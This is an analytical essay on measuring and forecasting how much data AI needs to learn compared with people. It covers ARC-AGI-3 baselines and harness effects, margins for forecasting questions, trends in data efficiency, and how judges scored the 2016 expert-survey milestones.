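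An AI can earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the human, although its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the capped ratio, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) An AI can therefore score 100% on a game without matching the human baseline on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says. For example, an AI that earns 115% on the first five levels of a six-level game could use 20% more actions than the human on the last level and still score 100%.

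ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning, tool use, or retries inside the model. Restarting a level also counts, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The game waits while the player thinks, so an AI that has worked out the rules can try thousands of moves in its own simulation before making one in the game. Byrnes would want the comparison to include those simulated moves.

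### Which people set the baseline

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play candidate games for 90 minutes, with $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. That is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Like the 100% for ARC-AGI-2, this figure is not a typical person's score.

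At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation had excluded the best player to avoid outliers. But on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the second-best player. By April 2026 the foundation had switched to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, these changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

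Half a point is probably a poor estimate of the effect on a strong model, because the leading models were scoring below 1% at the time. Suppose the second-best player needs 30 actions on a level and the median player needs 45. An AI that also needs 45 would score 44% on that level when compared with the second-best player, and 100% when compared with the median player.

The median also covers only the people who finished the level. The foundation's completion table for the public games shows how much this matters. Twelve people played a game called sp80, and two of them finished it. Assuming that the baseline uses all twelve, and taking the slower of the two middle players when there is an even number, as the rules require, the baselines come from these players:

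| Level of sp80 | Share of the game's score | People who finished, out of 12 | Player who sets the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | At least 10 | 6th or 7th best |
| 2 | 10% | 7 | 4th best |
| 3 | 14% | 5 | 3rd best |
| 4 | 19% | 5 | 3rd best |
| 5 | 24% | 3 | 2nd best |
| 6 | 29% | 2 | 2nd best |

From level 3 onwards, the median player of all twelve never finished. Those who finished were probably better than average at the game, so the median finisher becomes harder to beat as the levels get harder. On levels 5 and 6, which make up more than half of the game's score, the median finisher is also the second-best player, so the change of baseline made no difference there.

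Players solved the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%) across all 25 public games. This rate may understate what people can do, because many players seem to have given up early. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. They also had a financial reason to move on to an easier game, where they could earn another $5.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore mean about 48% (the average person who tried a game) or 100% (the median person who finished each level).

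### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Less than four months later, on September 2, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models.

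The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the foundation's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves, and OpenAI's software summarises long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result with the standard harness. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run with the standard harness.

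With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer per level, a data gap of about −0.3. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although the foundation had expected an AI able to solve a game to still need many more moves than a person.

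OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. That harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it leaves out companies' own settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both results.

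Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different questions. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. The adapter seems better for comparing AI with people, since a person remembers why they made a move. A harness that lets the model write and run programs gives it too much help for that comparison, because the human testers had no computer tools or even a scratch pad.

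The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness that Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The article also quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. That criticism applies more to the publicity than to the measurement, because the foundation ran both versions itself and published every result.

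Some other scores deserve more suspicion. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 100% is for the public games, which are easier. The foundation excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

Newer models score close to 100%, but with only one of the two harnesses. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The *Results* page doesn't list the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter.

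| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which company is ahead. It would also have changed the answer to a question about when an AI would score 85%. The answer was September 2, 2026 with the adapter, but none of these models had reached 85% with the standard harness by early December. All four models would have passed a threshold of 48%, the average tester's estimated score, with either harness. The average person would probably have scored below 48% on the games the models played, because those games were harder than the ones used for the estimate.

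### What kind of learning the score measures

ARC-AGI-3 measures sample efficiency in only one of the three senses: how much experience a learner needs within a single session. By that measure, Astra has matched people and probably overtaken them, at least in games of this kind.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent whose learning is easy to follow. The agent tests ideas about a game with short sequences of moves, then writes the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out, and useful code into files. It never changes the underlying model's parameters in response to the test games, so without those files it would have to work out every game again. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition, using one graphics processor for nine hours and no internet connection.

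ARC-AGI-3 scores don't include the data a model was trained on before the test, which for a leading model is tens of trillions of tokens or more. People also have earlier experience, but by Patel's comparison, models have still seen about five orders of magnitude more language than people have. Atari 100k programs had no earlier training, so a result on one test can't be used in place of a result on the other.

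Earlier training could also include practice on very similar games. Suppose a developer generates a million of them and a model makes 500 moves in each. The model then needs 200 moves in a new game that takes a person 400. Its data gap within the session is −0.3, but the gap is 6.1 if the 500 million practice moves count and the person has never played anything similar. More practice would improve the ARC-AGI-3 score but widen the total gap.

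Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice of this kind Astra had. The foundation suspects that models had such practice for the earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not companies intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither. To make such practice less useful, the foundation keeps 110 of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and gave them different mechanics from the public ones. This protects better against memorised solutions than against general practice at working out the rules of small puzzle games.

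Action counts also leave out money and computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. That difference would matter to an employer choosing between them, although the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall quickly.

The foundation reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn anything people can learn, and just as efficiently. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

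ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test lasting skills either, since a model that forgot each game as soon as it finished would get the same score. To measure lasting skills, testers could teach people and models the same new game, delete the models' notes, and test both again a month later. People would probably remember some of the rules, but a model would remember them only if its developer had trained it on the game in the meantime. Testers could then count how many examples that training took.

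## Choosing how many orders of magnitude to allow

A forecasting question about how much practice an AI needs to learn a lasting skill has to set a margin. The margin is the largest data gap, in orders of magnitude, that the question accepts between the AI and a human. Suppose a typical adult needs two hours of practice to learn to repair an unfamiliar pump. With a margin of 0, a robot must learn the repair in two hours or less. A margin of 1 allows it 20 hours, a margin of 2 allows 200, and a margin of 3 allows 2,000.

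A margin of 0 would require exact parity, which may never be possible to establish. If a robot needs 2.2 hours to learn a task and the true human figure could be anywhere between 1.6 and 2.5, nobody can tell which learns faster. Published figures will also often overstate what an AI needs, since few developers look for the minimum.

AI can also matter long before parity. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that very inefficient training can still pay off because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose worked tax returns cost $50 each. A trainee who learns from 100 of them costs $5,000 to train, or $2.50 per return over the next 2,000 returns. An AI with a data gap of 3 needs 100,000 examples, which cost $5 million, or 50 cents per return if it prepares 10 million.

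The research organisation Forethought expects something similar in AI research itself. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will still need much more data than they do to learn a new skill, but will make up for this with speed, numbers and knowledge. If that is right, a question with a margin of 0 would resolve yes only after AI had begun to transform research.

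Question writers have no standard method for choosing the margin. They could set it where forecasters are most uncertain, derive it from something an AI within that margin could do, or compare it with the error in measuring the gap. The pump, tax and salvage figures are invented.

### Ask where forecasters are uncertain

You learn most from a question whose answer you can't guess. Information theory measures this with binary entropy:

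entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a yes, and the result is in bits. A question at 50% yields 1 bit, like a coin toss. A question at 5% yields 0.29 bits on average, and one at 1% yields 0.08. A yes to the 1% question would be very informative (6.6 bits), but you would expect one only once in a hundred such questions.

This makes Dafoe's advice to aim for events near 50% more precise. But the question writer has to guess in advance which margin forecasters will give a 50% chance, and forecasters' views may change while the question is open. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly in 2026 that a margin that looked demanding in May could have been trivial by September.

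Asking about several margins at once avoids having to guess. Suppose forecasters give these probabilities that a robot will learn the pump repair within each limit before 2032:

| Margin | Practice allowed | Probability | Entropy if asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 1 | 20 hours | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 200 hours | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 2,000 hours | 85% | 0.61 bits |

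A writer who asked only about parity would expect to learn 0.29 bits. The four answers together yield an expected 2.09 bits, more than twice as much as the best single question. This is less than the sum of the last column, 2.62 bits, because the answers overlap. The ladder also remains informative if the writer has misjudged progress, since at least one of its questions will probably still be uncertain.

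The probabilities on a ladder can't fall as the margin widens, because a robot that learns in 20 hours has also learned within 200. A forecaster who gives 30% for a margin of 1 and 25% for a margin of 2 implies a −5% chance that the gap will end up between them. Giving 27.5% for both would improve the combined Brier score slightly if both questions resolve the same way, and from 0.65 to 0.60 if only the wider margin resolves yes. A forecasting site can prevent the mistake by asking for one probability distribution over the hours of practice and calculating all four probabilities from it.

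Entropy doesn't measure whether an answer matters. A question about whether anybody will pay for the pump test might also have a 50% chance of resolving yes, and its answer would also yield 1 bit. The choice of rungs should therefore depend partly on what the AI could do at each of them.

### Start from what the AI could then learn

Suppose people need H examples to learn a skill, and the world can supply S examples. An AI with a data gap of g needs H × 10^g, so it can learn the skill once

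g ≤ log₁₀(S/H).

| Skill | Examples a person needs (H) | Examples available (S) | Largest workable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a common tax return | 100 | 10 million | 5 |
| Salvaging a stranded ship | 20 | 400 | 1.3 |

An AI with a gap of 3 could learn to prepare the tax return from 1% of the available examples, but it would need 20,000 examples to learn salvage, 50 times as many as exist. A question about when AI will take over common office work could reasonably use a margin of 4 or 5, whereas one about rare skills should use a margin close to 1.

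The cost of examples can limit the gap more than their supply does. If a company expects to earn $50 million from the tax skill and each example costs $50, it can afford a million examples. The largest gap it can tolerate is then 4 orders of magnitude, although the supply would allow 5.

Forethought estimates that S for an ordinary job would be about 300 years of experience if 1,000 people in the occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months. For a job that takes three years to learn, S/H is then 100, so an AI could learn it from these recordings with a gap of up to 2 orders of magnitude. With 100,000 people recording, the limit would be 4. But some skills are specific to a single position, so the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job. If that job takes four months to learn and the AI watches for four months, S/H is 1 and the largest workable gap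 is 0.

S also depends on which companies are willing to share their data. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data. If only one company in a hundred allowed training, S would fall by a factor of 100 and the workable gap would shrink by 2 orders of magnitude. Forethought expects AI developers to get around this by paying very high prices for data, or by training a separate model for each company that its competitors can't use. A separate model would learn from only one company's data, so it would need to be more sample-efficient than a model trained on data from a whole industry.

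AI research will become a scarce-data skill whenever somebody invents a new technique. Forethought notes that today's models learned about the transformer, the design behind most of them, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. Suppose a person can learn a technique from five documents. If 5 million documents are available, an AI can learn it even if it needs a million times as much data as a person, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude. With only ten documents, the AI can need at most twice as much data as a person, a gap of 0.3. Forethought therefore thinks that AIs doing research could fall back below human level at using techniques they had invented, at least until they generated enough teaching material.

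Forethought nevertheless expects scarce data to delay AI only moderately. It argues that automated researchers would develop far more efficient learning methods inside data centres, and that these would work on real jobs because learning methods transfer well between subjects. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which used one method to learn both chess and Go. But AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, so it is poor evidence that a method that needs little data in one field will need little in another.

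The formula can also be used backwards to estimate the gap from known amounts of practice. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work with one. If "hours" means five and "millions" means five million, the AI's gap is more than 6 orders of magnitude. This estimate is rough because steering an arm and deciding what it should do are different skills.

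If the margin is derived this way, the count of the AI's data should include only real examples, because S includes only those. Forethought defines sample efficiency in the same way.

### Compare the margin with the measurement error

If the data gap is now G, the margin is m, and the gap closes by r orders of magnitude a year, the milestone is

(G − m)/r

years away. Suppose the best robot needs 20,000 hours of real practice to learn the pump repair, so G is 4. With m = 1 and r = 0.5, the wait is six years. Widening the margin to 2 shortens it to four years. At this rate, each order of magnitude in the margin is worth two years.

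Now suppose the robot also practised for 2 million hours in simulation. If the rules count those hours, G rises to 6 and the wait with a margin of 1 grows from six years to ten. That four-year difference is twice the effect of changing the margin by one order of magnitude. For language, the choice between counting only words and including the senses can change the gap by a similar amount. Defining "data" therefore matters more than choosing between margins of 1 and 2.

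Errors in the human figure usually matter less. Suppose people's learning times for the pump vary by a factor of about two around the median, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. With 60 people, a 95% interval for the median runs from about 1.6 to 2.5 hours. That moves the gap by 0.1 in either direction, or two to three months at r = 0.5. This error matters little if the rungs are one order of magnitude apart. A ladder with limits of 2, 2.5 and 3.2 hours would add little real precision, because adjacent rungs would differ by no more than the error in the baseline.

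### How fast data efficiency is improving

The calculated date is only as accurate as the value used for r. Giving the same learning test to people once and to new AI systems every year would provide direct evidence of r, but the recent measurements are of other things.

For language models, researchers usually compare a new training method with an old one. As *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains, they fix a reference method, find how its loss (prediction error) falls as it gets more data, and calculate how much data it would need to match the new method. If the reference method needs a billion tokens to match what the new method achieves with 100 million, the new method is ten times as data-efficient.

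Kim and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to estimate a 5.17-fold saving, but that figure is an extrapolation. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude. This is a single undated improvement over a baseline, so it doesn't give a yearly rate.

A competition that began in February 2026 does have dates. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), entrants train a language model on 100 million tokens and try to get the lowest loss, and one track has almost no limit on computing. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, beat the track's April record and published a reference curve for converting losses into data. Applying their curve to the earlier records gives a history that neither source reports:

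| Date in 2026 | Loss | Data efficiency compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | 3.402 | 3.9 times |
| March 19 | 3.045 | 10.1 times |
| April 23 | 3.001 | 12.1 times |
| June | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

Data efficiency rose by 0.41 orders of magnitude in the first three weeks, a rate of about 7 a year. From March 19 to June it rose by only 0.11, or 0.4 to 0.5 a year. The later rate is close to the 0.5 used above, though probably by coincidence.

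Much of the early progress came from adding known techniques to a simple starting point. On the second day, averaging the predictions of eight models raised the figure from 3.9 to 5.2. The gains also required more computing, with the April record using about 350 times as much as the first entry. Such gains may not continue. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that extra computing is a worse substitute for data when models are larger and data is more plentiful. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that repeated training on a fixed set of text eventually stops lowering the loss, although the training methods of Kim and colleagues can extend the gains from larger models.

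The result also depends on the reference. Mandal and colleagues' best system is 12.9 times as data-efficient as the ordinary method, but only 1.3 times as data-efficient as their own strong baseline. The measure of performance matters too. Measured by average accuracy on three question-answering tests, the same system is 16 times as efficient as the reference, and on one of those tests, SciQ, it is almost 20 times as efficient. On another, PIQA, changing the score by one standard error moves the estimate from 15 down to 8 or up to 18.

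Other estimates cover longer periods but measure savings in computing rather than data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that the computing needed for a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better text contributed a factor of 12 and better models a factor of 3.7. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a similar factor of 1.6 a year from a competition to train a small model quickly. Both annual figures are about 0.2 orders of magnitude. The annual saving in data would be about 0.1 orders of magnitude if developers reduced model size and data together, and up to 0.2 if they kept the model the same size.

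Even these computing figures are unsettled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that, with their uncertainty included, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and its author's 80% interval is 2-fold to 50-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains depend on the scale of training and are "strongly reference-dependent".

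The fastest sustained rate comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance. To separate learning from prior knowledge, *EdgeBench* measured how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because different models made similar first attempts at them. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5, which is about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. The fitted trend doubles every three months, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

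The models do seem to learn during these tasks. On 17 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points after one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. But scoring eight times as many points in two hours doesn't mean that a model needs an eighth of the data. In the researchers' fitted curves, the score early in a run rises roughly as time to the power β, so if β is 0.5, an eightfold gain in points is equivalent to a 64-fold gain in speed. A model can also score more by working faster and fitting more experience into the two hours, which doesn't improve its sample efficiency.

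The gap can even widen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year on average. If a question counts the data developers use, rather than the minimum needed, the gap grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and r is −0.4.

| Evidence | What changed | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* and Gundlach | Computing for a given performance | 0.2, or perhaps 0.1–0.2 in data |
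| Slowrun, first three weeks | Data for a given loss | 7 |
| Slowrun and *q0*, March 19 to June | Data for a given loss | 0.4–0.5 |
| *EdgeBench* | Points gained in two hours | 1.2–1.5 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Data used in training | −0.4 |

For the robot with a gap of 4 and a margin of 1, the wait would be 30 years at r = 0.1, six years at 0.5, and two and a half years at 1.2. At −0.4, the robot would never come within the margin. This evidence does not support a particular r for pump repair, or for any other skill on which people and AI have not repeatedly taken the same test. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and Forethought calls the trend unclear. But Gundlach thinks several more orders of magnitude are entirely possible, and AI that automates research could find them quickly. A forecaster should therefore spread probability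 over a wide range of rates, including zero.

### A complete sample-efficiency question

The following criteria for the pump are an invented example. They involve a physical skill because AI models already learn many digital tasks from a few examples within a session.

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Skill | Replace a worn seal in a 30-part pump that a named testing institute has designed and kept secret |
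| Performance level | At least 18 of 20 repaired pumps hold pressure, with at most 15 minutes for each repair |
| Human group | 60 randomly chosen adults who have never worked as mechanics. In March 2027 the median adult needed 2.0 hours, including time spent watching demonstrations. Adults who never passed count as slower than all who did. |
| Counting rule | All hours of demonstration and practice on real pumps count, added up across every robot that contributes. Simulated practice and replayed recordings don't count, but developers must report them. |
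| Earlier training | Anything is allowed except material about this pump |
| Test conditions | A person must be able to pass the test by operating the same robot remotely. Learning the repair may use at most $1 million of computing. Each developer gets one attempt at each margin. |
| Margins | Four questions, with limits of 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 hours. Passing within one limit also counts for every longer limit. |
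| Deadline | Before January 1, 2032 (UTC) |
| Fallback | The institute sets aside money to test the three leading robot systems in the last three months of 2031. If the design leaks, it uses a second secret pump with its own human baseline. If it can't run the tests, a named panel judges which limits any existing system would have met. |

One mechanic working 40 hours a week could provide 20 hours of demonstrations in half a week, 200 in five weeks, and 2,000 in about a year. A robot that met the 20-hour limit could learn a workshop's new machine almost at once, whereas one that met only the 2,000-hour limit would suit machines that many workshops own.

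The rules on earlier training and simulated practice suit a company deciding whether to buy such a robot. A scientist comparing how robots and people learn would need stricter rules.

Having a person operate the robot remotely separates the limits of its hardware from the limits of its learning. If the person can't do the repair through the robot's cameras and hands, more practice won't help, and a failure wouldn't be evidence about sample efficiency. The limit on computing prevents a developer from meeting a margin with a method too expensive for any workshop to use.

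The institute could also publish how many hours each system needed and repeat the test with a new pump every two years. If people needed two hours for each pump, and the best robot needed 1,500 hours in 2028 and 500 in 2030, the gap would have narrowed by 0.48 orders of magnitude in two years. For this kind of work, r would then be about 0.24, and forecasters could use it to set the margins of the next question.

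## Who decides whether the milestone was reached

The pump question names an institute to run the test and a panel to step in if the institute can't. Most milestone forecasts don't name a judge, so volunteers end up judging them years later. The best-documented case is the 2016 survey of AI researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017). Besides HLMI, it covered 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Each of the 352 respondents saw only a few of these tasks, so a typical task drew 25 to 50 answers.

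### What "feasible" asks of a judge

As in the later surveys, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

This clause removes a trivial pathway, which Parallel illustrates with a good example. Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would become superhuman at Othello purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero method would very probably have managed it, but nobody built a powerful Othello program that way, so the prediction would be wrong even though it was right about what was feasible.

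The drawback is that a judge has to assess systems that don't exist. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one, even for years, is only weak evidence that it isn't. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast was that AI would beat the best human players of *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, in three years. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that this was again the task they expected soonest in 2022, and that AI still hadn't done it in 2023. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, marked the task as not met, but thought the main reason was that no lab had seriously tried. The judgment may therefore have reflected a lack of effort rather than a limit on what AI could do.

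It also becomes unclear when the milestone was reached. If a lab demonstrates a system in March 2023 after eight months' work, the task was feasible by July 2022, and perhaps earlier.

### Two tasks that limit the AI's experience

Several of the 32 tasks concern sample efficiency. One is to recognise a new object after seeing one labelled picture of it. Another is to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. A third is to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge.

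| Task | 2016, everyone's curves averaged | 2016, median of people who named years | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go with a human's number of games | 17.6 years (about 2034) | 8.5 years (late 2024) | 2032 |
| Atari in 20 minutes | 6.6 years (about the start of 2023) | 5 years (2021) | 2027 |

The Go milestone is already overdue by one summary of the 2016 answers, but not due for another seven years by the other. A judge therefore has to decide which forecast to score as well as whether the event happened.

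One task in the survey was for an AI to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The survey told respondents that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, about 2,000 times the 50,000 that the champion Lee Sedol had probably played in his life. The wording doesn't specify whether the AI may also study records of other people's games, as professionals do, or practise in a simulation it has learned.

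The Atari task poses a different problem because researchers run a slightly different test. EfficientZero beat a professional tester on 14 of 26 games, just over half. But it played each game for nearly two hours, more than five times the practice the task permits, and its opponent was stronger than a novice, so the result doesn't show whether the milestone has been reached. Today's general models might beat novices within minutes, but their training data probably includes walkthroughs of the games, which a strict judge could count as game-specific knowledge.

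Levermore marked both the Go task and the 20-minute Atari task as not met. Labs had neglected these two tasks, along with *Angry Birds* and folding laundry. Asked what labs could have done if they had tried, he guessed a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two of the four. A scorer who took "feasible" literally would have had to rely on guesses like this to decide whether a milestone was met.

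### Whether Agent57 could play "all Atari games"

Another task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual benchmark. Grace (2020) checked this result against the task's wording phrase by phrase in *Atari early*.

Agent57 seemed to have outperformed professional testers. The human scores for at least 49 of the games came from a professional tester, and the rest probably met a similar standard. Grace found higher scores online for a few games, so the tester wasn't a champion, but the task didn't require beating one. As far as Grace could tell, Agent57 also used no game-specific knowledge.

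"All Atari games" was harder, because there are hundreds. But researchers had chosen 50 of the 57 semi-randomly from 123 suitable games, which suggested that a lab could extend the success to the others within a year. Grace also guessed that respondents had been thinking of the benchmark, or at most of games for one Atari console. Grace knew of no other flaw in the result but advised waiting a few weeks in case one emerged.

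Grace concluded that the task was more likely feasible than not. The median respondent had given it a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, though only 19 people had answered that version of the question.

Success on 50 games is good but not conclusive evidence of success on the rest. Even if the 50 were a random sample of the 123, a program that could play all 50 might still fail on as many as five of the other 73, at the 95% confidence level. Someone judging what Agent57 had achieved would have to wait until somebody tried those games, but someone judging whether the milestone was feasible can assume that DeepMind would fix any failures within a year.

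Levermore and Alexander both listed the same task as not met in 2023. Levermore probably did so because he counted only what labs had publicly achieved. Alexander's table describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is much harder than beating a tester with two hours' practice. It also describes the laundry task as folding as well as the best humans, but the survey specified the median clothing-store employee. Judges who work from a short label may be answering a different question from the one the forecasters saw.

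### How one verdict moved the experts' score

Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The experts had expected about nine. He first gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better, and revised it to 0.21 after readers persuaded him to change two verdicts. He now counted the *StarCraft II* task as not met and the task of explaining a machine's moves in a game as met.

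The *StarCraft* verdict did not affect the overall score. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had been asked about, which was 50% for *StarCraft*, and a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the task was achieved. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, that increase accounts for the entire 0.025 revision.

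The same arithmetic shows what other judges' verdicts would have done to the same forecasts:

| Verdicts | Tasks met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Levermore's original list | 10 | 0.19 |
| Levermore's revised list | 10 | 0.21 |
| Revised list, with the Python task not met | 9 | 0.19 |
| Alexander's first table | 11 | 0.24 |
| Alexander's second table | 9 | 0.19 |

Alexander's two tables appear in the same article. The first lists the milestones for transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as met, and the second doesn't.

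Whether the experts did better than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25, depends on the judge. If every changed verdict concerned a task with a 10% forecast, the experts would score 0.14 with seven tasks met, the low end of Levermore's range, and 0.34 with 15, the high end. There is better evidence that they knew something about the order in which tasks would be met, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks.

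### What the reviewers disagreed about

The *StarCraft* task was to beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, including many professionals, and Levermore initially counted that as enough. One reader objected that it had never overtaken the champions. Another replied that DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed, and that a lab could probably remove the limit and teach the program to read the screen. The objection is about who counts as "the best" players, but the reply is about what a lab could do in a year, which past matches couldn't show.

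The sorting task required a system to learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore counted it as met because of an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers 3.38 times as fast as a standard method. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts initially disagreed because the survey had asked for a neural network that learned to sort in a particular way, but he later deferred to Levermore. Stein-Perlman's first view seems right, because people had designed the fast algorithm around a learned component and the task wasn't meant to test speed.

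They also disagreed about a task that required writing Python code for sorting when "given only" a specification and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could write the code, but it had trained on public programs that included the answer. Levermore took "given" to mean given after training. If training data counted too, almost no modern language model could qualify for any task.

Levermore ruled that AI couldn't yet earn high grades for a history essay, because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He later thought that GPT-4 could, and that OpenAI had probably finished developing its abilities by his February cut-off. But OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4 by then, so he kept his ruling.

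All these lists are now out of date. The survey's combined forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, was about 2050. Models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, so a judge could hardly deny that they have reached that milestone. The forecast for mathematical research was about 2060. That milestone requires theorems publishable in a top journal, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof far exceeded that standard. Any remaining argument would be about whether AI does this "routinely and autonomously" and comes up with the theorems itself, as the wording also requires.

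### Choosing the judge in advance

A question can name a publication whose figures decide the answer. This leaves little to dispute unless the publication stops, as the Loebner Prize did, or never includes the figure. An expert who checked 100 of the AI-written questions from Bosse and colleagues found three that needed annulling, all for lack of data. A US government shutdown had halted one source, and the permitted sources for the other two never published the numbers. A publication can also reveal the answer before forecasting closes. The Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting forecasts of METR's time horizons when METR published a new record, so panelists who answered in the last few days could have known about a result that wasn't available to earlier panelists.

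Authors who judge their own questions know what they meant, but they may also want to have been right. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 60% probability to progress on *StarCraft* through deep learning. He marked the forecast false, though he admitted that a "somewhat plausible interpretation" would have made it true. This worsened his Brier score on that question from 0.16 to 0.36. The State of AI team's generous grade for its ImageNet prediction is probably more typical.

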